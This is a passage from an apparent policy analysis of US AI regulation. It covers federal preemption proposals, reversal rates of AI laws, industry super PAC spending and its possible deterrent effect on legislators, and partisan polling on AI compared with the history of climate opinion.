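Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier models, but thought it preempted state law so broadly that it would be harmful overall. He would have accepted a trade in which Congress replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

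The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on July 23, came close to that trade. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. In their place, the act would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has.

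Preemption like this would count as a reversal of three state laws, but it might not be a loss. The loss is the value of the state rules minus the value of whatever replaces them. If the three state laws are together worth $30 million a year and the FRONTIER Act would be worth $40 million, the Act would add $10 million a year, while the 2025 moratorium would have cost the full $30 million.

On November 19, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

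A floor would remove most of the danger to strong state laws, though someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective." It would also remove much of what the industry wants. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, argues for one national standard because companies now face conflicting state demands. For example, some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so.

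The CCIA estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The argument about conflicting state rules is stronger than the estimate, but it is weakest for frontier safety laws, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text.

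*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, Schruers, Fiefia and the director of the privacy center all doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. A bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A 10 percent chance of preemption per two-year term therefore looks too high for the next Congress, if preemption means overriding state laws and putting little in their place.

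Safety advocates didn't start the push for preemption. Technology companies have complained about a patchwork of state laws since California voters approved a privacy law in 2020, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). By the CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Only a few of those dealt with catastrophic risk, so the industry could have complained of a patchwork even without them.

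### Where each rule stands

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Aimed at | In force | Weakened | Delayed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Both | No | No | No | January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophic risk | Never (vetoed) | – | – | – |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | General | No | – | By five months | May 2026, before it took effect |
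| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mostly general | Partly | Main duties kept | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months | No |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Since January 2026 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Main duties start January 2027 | Before the final text | No | No |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Never (died in Senate) | – | – | – |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | General | Signed | No | No | No |
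| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Enacted, not in effect as of July | No | No | No |

### Reversals per rule-year

Seven of these rules were adopted, and each could be reversed from the day it became official. The executive order lasted 1.2 years before it was reversed, and Colorado's law lasted 2.0. By December 2, 2026, the EU act had lasted 2.3 years, SB 53 1.2, the RAISE Act 1.0, Connecticut's law about half a year and Illinois's slightly less. The seven rules lasted a combined 8.6 years with two reversals, a rate of 23 percent a year.

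Chance could easily have produced no reversals or five instead of two. A standard 95 percent interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from 3 to 84 percent a year. The lower end corresponds to an expected 0.24 reversals over this period, which would give a 2.5 percent chance of seeing two or more. The upper end corresponds to an expected 7.2, which would give the same chance of seeing two or fewer. Dividing these expected counts by 8.6 gives the annual rates.

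| Group | Reversals | Rule-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven rules | 2 | 8.6 | 23% | 3–84% |
| Without the executive order | 1 | 7.4 | 14% | 0.3–76% |
| General laws (Colorado, EU, Connecticut) | 1 | 4.8 | 21% | 0.5–115% |
| Catastrophic-risk laws (California, New York, Illinois) | 0 | 2.5 | 0% | 0–146% |

(A hazard rate can be above 100 percent. At 115 percent, a law has a 68 percent chance of reversal within a year.)

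The results depend as much on how cases are classified as on chance. Treating Colorado's rewrite as dilution rather than reversal leaves one reversal among the seven rules and cuts the overall rate to 11 percent. Counting time only from the day a law takes effect would remove Colorado and New York from the data.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if reversals were independent. One act of Congress could override the California, New York and Illinois laws together, so they provide less information than three unrelated laws would.

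The seven rules are also famous, and were chosen partly because people fought over them. State legislators enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 alone. If they had reversed two of those within a year, the reversal rate would be 1.5 percent.

No government has reversed a catastrophic-risk law after enactment, but that doesn't show that such laws are less likely to be reversed than general ones. Even if they faced the same 21 percent annual hazard, there would be a 59 percent chance of seeing no reversals in 2.5 rule-years.

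There are better reasons to expect the frontier laws to fare differently from Colorado's. Colorado's law would have affected employers, banks, landlords and insurers across the state, which gave it many potential opponents. The frontier laws apply to a few rich developers, at least one of which, Anthropic, wants more regulation. Most of those developers already write safety frameworks, so repeal would save them little.

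The AI record should still change an analyst's estimate somewhat. The five state laws have had one reversal in a combined 5.0 law-years, which is about 3.3 times as likely if the true hazard of reversal is 10 percent a year as it is if the hazard is 2 percent. An analyst who initially thought 2 percent was four times as likely as 10 percent should now consider the two almost equally likely, which raises the expected hazard from 3.6 percent to about 5.6 percent.

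The backlash term should be much smaller than that. If counter-mobilization was responsible for a tenth of the decision to revoke Biden's order and half of Colorado's rewrite, it caused the equivalent of 0.6 reversals in 8.6 rule-years, or 7 percent a year. Both shares are guesses. Most of that 7 percent wasn't a response to campaigns about catastrophic risk, because the Colorado law that businesses fought was about discrimination.

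## Do wins now make later wins harder or easier?

In the worked example, a 2.5 percent cut in future wins canceled the grant's gain. A cut that small can't be found in any legislative record, so an analyst has to estimate the spillover on future wins from its causes. Well-organized opponents and fear of attack ads lower the value of later rules. Copying between states and new supporters who join because of the fight raise it. States usually copy only laws that pass, while the harmful effects mostly come from the attempt, so attempts that will probably fail are the most likely to do harm overall.

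### Influence from money that nobody spends

The federal sugar program was worth over $1 billion to American producers in 1998, but the industry gave politicians only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) suggest that such sums are small because a group can change what a politician supports by threatening to fund a rival, and if the threat works, the group keeps its money.

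Their model has two candidates and an interest group that wants a policy voters dislike. The group tells each candidate how much it will give, depending on the positions both candidates take. A candidate who refuses loses a contribution and may also face a better-funded opponent. In their example, a group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she won't cooperate. She then supports the policy as much as she would for a $12,000 contribution with no threat. The weaker candidate gets nothing but supports the policy as much as for an $8,000 contribution, so the group has bought $20,000 worth of support for $2,000.

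A group can make the same threat in every race. Eleven sugar industry committees each had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could legally give a candidate. Together they could threaten to give $110,000 to an opponent of each House winner, or $48 million across 435 races. That is 40 times what the industry's committees gave House candidates. The legal limit doesn't apply to the independent ads that super PACs buy.

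Leading the Future's main committee held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios. That would pay for about four more campaigns like the $8 million one against Alex Bores. A member of Congress who sponsored a safety bill alone could reasonably worry about being the next target. But if 50 members sponsored it, the committee would have only $630,000 to spend against each. Advocates can weaken the threat by recruiting many sponsors before they announce a bill.

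Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. As it predicts, committees that gave to both parties rarely funded both candidates in the same race, and they mostly supported candidates who won easily. Leading the Future's spending in safe seats fits this pattern, although a group that only wanted meetings would spend the same way. The tests cover who receives money but not whether threats change votes, so the $12,000 in the example comes from the model's assumptions.

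In the model, candidates believe every threat, so the interest group never has to carry one out. Leading the Future did carry out its threat, perhaps because legislators doubted that it would. The model also includes only one interest group at a time, but Bores had more outside money supporting him than opposing him, and other legislators may now expect similar help. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argues that the money supporting Bores undermined the plan to intimidate lawmakers.

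If threats do work, an analyst who measures counter-mobilization by the money spent will underestimate it, most of all where legislators give in without resisting.

### Are legislators afraid?

Eric Neyman wrote in his April 2026 *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that friends who worked on AI policy in Washington had told him members of Congress were getting advice to avoid pro-safety positions, in case the super PAC Leading the Future attacked them. This account is second-hand, and Neyman named neither the members nor their advisers. He was also asking readers to donate to Bores, whose victory he thought would make the super PAC look like "a paper tiger."

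One reader pointed out that this strategy works only if politicians and their advisers, who have strong reasons to judge this correctly, overestimate what the money can do. A reply noted that attack ads are unpleasant to face even if they don't lose the candidate any votes. Neyman expected legislators to read too much into the result and to draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss. If he was right, Bores's four-point defeat should have made them more afraid.

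Axios concluded the opposite after the June primaries, writing that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic." Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the same safety law. Legislators also had little evidence to judge by, since Fortune (2026) reported that the Lasher-Bores race was the only one of 35 elections with AI money so far that the two sides had both fought over.

Statements from members of Congress can't settle whether fear deters them from regulating AI. Several promised to regulate it after the midterms, but members who say so in public have already decided to take the risk. Fear would affect undecided members, who have no reason to announce that they dropped a bill.

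### Opponents who stay organized

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that the 2024 California bill had been the safety movement's easiest chance because its opponents weren't yet organized. The fight united AI companies, open-source developers and skeptical academics against it, and Leicht concluded that "any future fight will be harder." He thought the same coalition would have formed if Governor Newsom had signed the bill, but advocates would at least have had a law.

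Some of his other worries now look overstated. He expected the veto to give governments elsewhere an excuse to do nothing, but three states, including California, enacted catastrophic-risk laws within two years. Newsom set up a working group on AI rules when he vetoed SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025). A year later he signed the weaker SB 53. A failed bill can therefore help a later one, although organized opponents might be expected to get a weaker law.

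The industry has since changed who will sit in California's legislature. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the 2026 races, and almost all of their favored candidates won, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's* (2026). At least nine business-backed Democrats will join the legislature. In one Assembly primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Ada Briceño, a labor leader, and promoting her rival, who advanced in her place. Most of that money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire.

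This kind of spending can lower the value of future wins even if it frightens nobody, because it changes who votes on the next bill. It will probably continue. A strategist for California Leads, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, said "we aren’t taking our foot off the gas for 2028."

Much of this opposition may be unrelated to AI safety. California Leads and the other large committee, Grow California, say they aren't advocating for any particular issue, and Airbnb has little reason to care about frontier models. Losses caused by committees that formed for other reasons don't belong in the backlash term.

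Winning a fight can also exhaust the winners. The net benefit formula already subtracts defense spending, so the spillover should include only lasting damage, such as donors who stop giving or allies who don't want another fight. There is little sign of either. Brad Carson said in April 2026 that Public First's nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand, according to Axios. Anthropic, its only disclosed donor, had given $20 million by then, so at least $30 million came from others.

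### How one law can help the next

Legislators who copy another state's law start with a text that has already survived lobbying and been signed by a governor. Illinois, for example, followed California and New York in adopting a safety framework for the largest models, according to *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), a release from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.

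An ambitious law can also make other states more cautious. The first draft of Texas's AI law, introduced in December 2024, resembled the broad act that Colorado had passed that year, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The version that took effect in 2026 was no longer a general AI law.

Complying with one law can reduce a company's reasons to fight the next. Suppose a developer spends $5 million writing a safety framework for the first state and $200,000 filing the same document in each additional state. Defeating another identical law would save it at most $200,000, which is less than a serious lobbying campaign costs. The company may even prefer a wider rule that makes its competitors spend $5 million too.

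But this works only if the laws match. A state that adds a new duty, as Illinois did with audits, gives companies a new cost to avoid. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes the central problem for startups as inconsistency between rules, not any single rule. Engine lobbies for startups, so it has reason to stress the burden. Still, a series of slightly different laws strengthens the case for preemption in a way that identical laws wouldn't.

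Attacks can also bring in new allies. In *COALITION LETTER* (2026), Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups asked several Democrats in Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The signers included groups that work on children's online safety and disability rights. They shared an opponent because preemption would threaten state laws protecting children as well as those on catastrophic risk. But signing a letter takes little effort, and it doesn't show that these groups would spend money or call in political favors for a frontier safety bill.

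Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, legislators who wrote major state AI laws, won House seats in November 2026 with help from Public First, according to NDTV Profit. A law can evidently be useful to its sponsor even after it is reversed. Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, as Miller and colleagues report, even though Colorado had replaced its 2024 law six months before the election.

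Neither victory is strong evidence of what voters think of AI laws. Wiener's only opponent in November was another Democrat, and Israel was a central topic of the race, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*. His victory statement focused on housing, health care and clean energy, though it also mentioned the threat of AI. Rutinel won during a Democratic wave. Leading the Future had not opposed either man by the June primaries, so their wins don't show that a sponsor can win despite an $8 million campaign against them.

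Wiener and Rutinel show that writing a strong AI law need not end a political career. They can also help draft federal bills, which may matter more than their two votes. But an estimate should credit the state laws only with how much they raised each man's chance of reaching Congress, and Wiener was already a prominent state senator when he wrote SB 1047.

### Should advocates build a mass movement?

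Leicht also thinks that safety advocates could damage their own cause even without industry opposition. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argued that a mass movement needs a stable demand and a visible measure of success, and that AI safety has neither, because useful policies change with the technology and nobody can see extinction risk fall the way they can see road deaths fall. He expects members to drift toward causes that are easier to rally around, such as jobs or anger at technology companies.

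Leicht also fears that organizing public concern would make it less persuasive. He credits apparently spontaneous opposition for the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. If safety donors had organized that opposition beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as manufactured. Opponents could also blame expert groups for anything extreme the movement did. He would rather fund groups that speak for a particular constituency, and gives Encode's work with young people as an example.

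Something close to what he feared happened in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack. The violence didn't stop Illinois lawmakers from passing their frontier safety law the next month, but it may have hurt the movement's reputation in ways that a single vote wouldn't show.

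Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organized constituencies will shape the result. If the safety community stays out, he said, "its concerns will be left out." This is a good answer to the worry about drift, because voters angry about data centers and jobs are already organizing, and safety advocates can't prevent that by staying out. It is a weaker answer to the worry about credibility, since experts who stay apart from a movement are harder to blame for it.

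Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, rejects Leicht's account of SB 1047. In his view, companies will fight any serious bill whenever it appears, but people notice the opposition only once the fight begins, so the bill seems to have created it. He also argues that advocates could not have passed a law before the industry noticed, because a bill takes months to become law and companies can prepare a campaign in weeks. By his count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had those jobs anyway. He thinks waiting would give companies more time to prepare and deprive advocates of the practice and alliances they need.

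If Green-Lowe is right, a campaign affects the timing of opposition but not the amount, and the harmful spillover is close to zero. That is plausible for lobbying, because a company can assign a lobbyist it already employs to a new bill. It is less convincing for a super PAC that depended on a few rich people deciding to write very large checks. Delay might also have helped advocates, since voters became more worried about AI during 2026, though nobody could have counted on that in 2024.

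### Counting bills before and after the super PAC

If Leading the Future frightened legislators, we would expect fewer or weaker safety bills after its launch in August 2025. An analyst could compare the number of bills, the share that became law and the number of sponsors from each party before and after the launch. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* provides the figures below for 2024 and 2025, and MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* provides the 2023 figure. Both cover AI bills on every subject, not just safety.

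| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | – | – |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |

The share of bills enacted fell before the super PAC Leading the Future could have had much effect. Of the 46 states that enacted AI laws in 2025, 39 had done so by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The number of bills also nearly doubled, and many of the new ones may never have had a serious chance of passing. An analyst who compared 2024 with 2026 would attribute to the super PAC a decline that had already begun.

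Legislators still introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, by Engine's count. But only 29 states had enacted AI laws by midyear, ten fewer than a year earlier. Tech Policy Press suggests that federal preemption efforts may have contributed to the drop. The legislative calendar probably did too, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. That could explain up to four of the ten states.

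Combining counts from different sources can make it look as if AI bills have become harder to pass when they haven't. Transparency Coalition counted 84 AI laws in the first half of 2026. Dividing that by Engine's count of 1,500 bills gives a passage rate of less than 6 percent, about half the rate for 2025. But this compares half a year of laws with a whole session of bills, and each group uses its own definition of an AI bill. For 2025, for example, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector, according to IAPP (2026), while MultiState counted 1,208 on all AI subjects.

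The national enactment rate also depends on which states are in session. On the five most common topics in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter, according to the think tank AEI. In a year when the Texas legislature doesn't meet, the national rate can fall even if no legislator has become more cautious.

A better comparison would use one source and follow the same states over time. It would compare bills on catastrophic risk with other AI bills, since economic and political changes should affect both. If fear of the super PAC Leading the Future matters, bills on catastrophic risk should decline most among legislators who plan to run for Congress, because the group spends most of its money on congressional races. The comparison should also include what each bill requires, because a frightened legislator might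 introduce a weak bill instead of none.

Counting sponsors by party could help separate the influence of the super PAC Leading the Future from that of the White House. President Trump issued his order against state AI laws only four months after the super PAC launched, and the White House pressed a Republican in Utah to drop his bill. A decline only among Republican sponsors would suggest pressure from the White House, while a decline in both parties would fit the super PAC's influence better. Neither pattern would be proof, because public opinion was changing at the same time.

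Even a careful comparison could detect only large effects, such as legislators abandoning a third of their safety bills, and would miss the loss of a fiftieth. If chance alone changed the number of bills, a total of 1,500 would typically vary by about 39, or 2.6 percent, from year to year. That variation is already as large as the cut that canceled the hypothetical grant's gain, and the real total has varied far more, nearly doubling in one year.

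So far there is no sign of a general collapse in state AI regulation. The Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. In December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported bipartisan interest in state rules. But much of the new activity concerns chatbots and children. Legislators may have chosen those subjects because parents demanded action, or because they wanted to avoid a fight over frontier models.

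### Choosing a number

An analyst can't get a figure from the records and has to combine guesses about the separate effects. Suppose fear of attack lowers the value of future wins by 6 percent. If the campaign caused a sixth of that fear, the same share as in the middle estimate of Leading the Future's induced spending, it lowered that value by 1 percent. Suppose also that an enacted law raises the value of future wins by 10 percent because other states copy it. If the campaign raised its bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, it added an expected 1 percent, and the two effects cancel out.

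With the same level of alarm, the net spillover would be plus 2 percent for a campaign that raised the chance by 30 points and minus 0.8 percent for one that raised it by two points. If future wins are worth $500 million, the second campaign's spillover would be a loss of $4 million, about three times the direct value of its two-point gain.

The one-sixth share could easily be too low, because legislators' fear depends on whom Leading the Future attacks as well as on how much it spends. If the ten-point campaign caused half the fear, its net spillover would be minus 2 percent, a $10 million loss that exceeds the campaign's $6.3 million gain. An attack can also bring new donors and publicity, even if the bill fails, and these could offset some of the loss. A net spillover of about minus 2 to plus 2 percent is a reasonable range for a ten-point campaign, with no strong reason to favor either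 sign.

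## Is AI regulation becoming a partisan issue?

The 2 percent hazard rate suggested earlier for a state AI law assumes that the law's prospects don't depend much on who wins the next election. If one party comes to oppose AI safety rules, each change of government could reverse them. Democratic voters were less worried about AI than Republican voters in 2023 and are now more worried. Majorities of voters in both parties still support most of the safety duties that pollsters have asked about, but politicians are further apart than their voters.

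### What a partisan gap would cost

Suppose a party opposed to a rule has a 25 percent chance in each four-year term of gaining enough power to reverse it, and a 40 percent chance of reversing it if it gains that power. That adds a 10 percent risk of reversal per term, or 2.6 percent a year. For the invented law worth $10 million a year, the hazard rate rises from 2 to 4.6 percent, and the value of the ten-point gain falls from $9.1 million to $8.0 million.

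Republicans are unlikely to control California's government soon, so a partisan gap threatens California's law mainly through Congress and the White House. In a state where control often changes, the gap threatens such laws through the state legislature itself.

A partisan gap can also help advocates, because a party that adopts AI safety as its own issue will pass more rules where it governs. The three states that have enacted catastrophic-risk laws, California, New York and Illinois, all had Democratic governors and legislatures at the time. Partisanship may therefore raise the chance of enactment in some states while raising the hazard rate elsewhere.

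### Democrats and Republicans have traded places

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has the longest polling series by party. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the share who are more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

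| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

The national total was 52 percent in both 2023 and June 2026 because growing concern among Democrats offset declining concern among Republicans.

As fewer Republicans were mainly concerned about AI, the share who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2026, while the share who were mainly excited barely changed, from 9 to 10 percent. Concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in either party.

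Concern about AI, support for regulating it, and trust in regulators are different attitudes. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats.

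The obvious explanation is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. A differently worded Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump took office, is consistent with this, as 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). An analyst who read these answers as views on regulation would conclude that Republicans had become more supportive of it.

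The change in attitudes toward AI companies is harder to explain away. In 2024, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who doubted that US companies would develop AI responsibly were within a percentage point of each other. By 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans did. The companies were much the same, though several of their leaders had become visibly friendly with Trump.

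### How large a gap has to be

A poll's margin of error describes how far chance alone is likely to move a result. For a percentage near 50, the usual 95 percent margin is roughly 98 points divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, each party's figure has a margin of 4.4 points. The gap combines both errors:

Margin on the gap = √(4.4² + 4.4²) = 6.2 points

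Comparing the gap between two such polls combines the errors again, which gives a margin of error of 8.8 points. An increase in the gap from 5 points to 9 is well within that margin.

Real margins of error are larger than sample size alone implies, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to match the population. A February 2026 survey (AP-NORC, 2026) reported a margin of 6.1 points for its 406 Republicans and 6.0 points for its 524 Democrats, so the margin on the gap between the parties was 8.6 points.

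Pew's samples are much bigger. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) draws on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. If about 1,500 of them leaned toward each party, the margin of error on the gap was around 4 points, so the 7-point gap is probably real. The 6-point change since 2025 only just exceeds its margin of about 5 points. The 20-point swing since 2023 is far too large to be due to chance.

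### Regulation in general and particular duties

Democrats were somewhat more supportive of regulation from the beginning, even when they were less worried about AI. In a 2023 Pew survey reported by Governing (2023), 39 percent of Republicans and about a quarter of Democrats thought government regulation of AI would go too far.

In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, describe the parties as "of one mind," partly because party made no significant difference after they adjusted for ideology, race, age and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap so much that adjusting for one can hide the effect of the other. The unadjusted 12-point gap still matters to legislators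 because they answer to actual voters.

The gap looked twice as large in early 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to ScienceBlog, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said too little. The survey included 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, so a 24-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may still overstate disagreement about regulation itself, because Democrats were judging a Republican administration.

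The partisan gap nearly disappears when pollsters describe a specific duty. In a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support government certification of AI systems and audits of systems already in use, but the differences were within the margin of error (RCR Wireless, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025). The gap was also within the margin of error in a 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters about "regulatory guardrails" (Tech.co, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*).

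| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should strictly regulate AI (Eichen and colleagues) | April 2025 | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (ScienceBlog) | Feb.–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| The industry needs regulatory guardrails (Tech.co) | 2026 | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Government should certify AI systems (RCR Wireless) | July–Aug. 2025 | 81% | 84% | −3 |
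| Government should be able to audit AI in use (RCR Wireless) | July–Aug. 2025 | 78% | 82% | −4 |

These polls asked different questions, so the table can't be read as a trend. Most of the evidence on specific duties is also from the summer of 2025, and about half of the rise in Democrats' concern since 2023 came after that.

Democrats and Republicans seem to disagree on AI questions that touch an older argument between the parties. In May 2026, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans wanted AI regulation to put the public interest first, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Proposals for company audits therefore start with much better odds of Republican support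 than proposals for an AI treaty.

Competition with China is another such argument, but it hasn't turned most Republicans against AI regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April survey in which more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when told that the US might lose its lead.

### What wording and sponsors can do

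The size of the partisan gap in concern about AI depends on which survey answers are counted. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI in March 2026, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89 and 78 percent and narrows the gap to 11 points. Republicans are worried too, but less intensely, and intense concern is probably what makes voters punish a legislator for repealing a law.

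Poll results also depend on which answers people are offered. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that when NBC News asked in March 2026 which party would handle AI better, 20 percent chose Republicans and 19 percent Democrats, while 57 percent said neither or that both were about the same. A month later, voters in a Fox News poll favored Democrats 51 to 46, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026). Fox's totals left almost nobody undecided, so the difference evidently came from people without a real preference picking a side, not from opinion hardening in a month.

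People also tend to agree with whatever argument they hear. In the Maryland survey, 59 to 69 percent agreed with arguments against slowing innovation, and 77 to 84 percent agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance, so many must have agreed with both. A sponsor who asked about only one side could truthfully report majority support for it.

Polling on preemption is a particular problem because interested groups paid for much of it. TechNet, a technology industry group, commissioned a June 2025 survey in which most voters preferred a national framework to state-led regulation. Demand Progress, which opposes preemption, commissioned a survey six months later. In that survey, 61 percent of Democrats said that supporting a block on state AI rules would count against a Democratic member of Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight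 GOP Attacks* (2025).

Both results can be right, because a voter may want one national standard and still object to removing state rules before it exists. Neither question measures how far apart the parties are on preemption, and voters may not have firm views on it. When a December 2025 Fox News poll asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

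Safety advocates' own polls call for the same caution. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors a careful approach to AI and published the 2026 "guardrails" figures, also sponsored a poll in July 2023. In that poll, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Massachusetts researchers used firmer wording in 2025 and found that 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought AI *will* threaten humanity's future. Because the wording differed, the lower figures don't show that worry fell over those two years.

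### How long climate opinion gave warning

Climate change is the usual example of an issue that became partisan late. It became prominent in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human-caused warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during that year's presidential campaign to fight it.

For about a decade, Democratic and Republican voters held similar views on global warming. In Gallup polls in the late 1990s, just under half of each group said its effects had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only about four in ten Republicans, a gap of roughly 35 points.

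Party leaders had begun to separate first. In late 1997, President Bill Clinton's White House campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues polled Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. In 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the treaty.

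Political scientists call such signals from leaders "cues." Few voters have time to work out a position on a technical subject, so many adopt the position of politicians they trust. People who follow politics closely hear the cues first. That would explain why Pew found the shift in views on AI among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, but it doesn't prove that leaders caused the shift. Committed partisans could also be reacting to the same news in different ways.

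Climate advocates therefore had about ten years of warning, if it started with the Kyoto fight and ended with the wide partisan gap of 2008. They would have seen little sign of trouble in a 1998 poll or in votes in Congress. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that set limits only for richer countries. A lopsided vote can mean that the parties agree for the moment, or that they haven't yet decided to fight over the issue.

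After the split, US international climate policy changed with the presidency. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement, Trump took it out, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered another withdrawal on his first day back in office. These reversals are the extreme form of the hazard in the worked example, and they affected an executive action that needed no vote in Congress.

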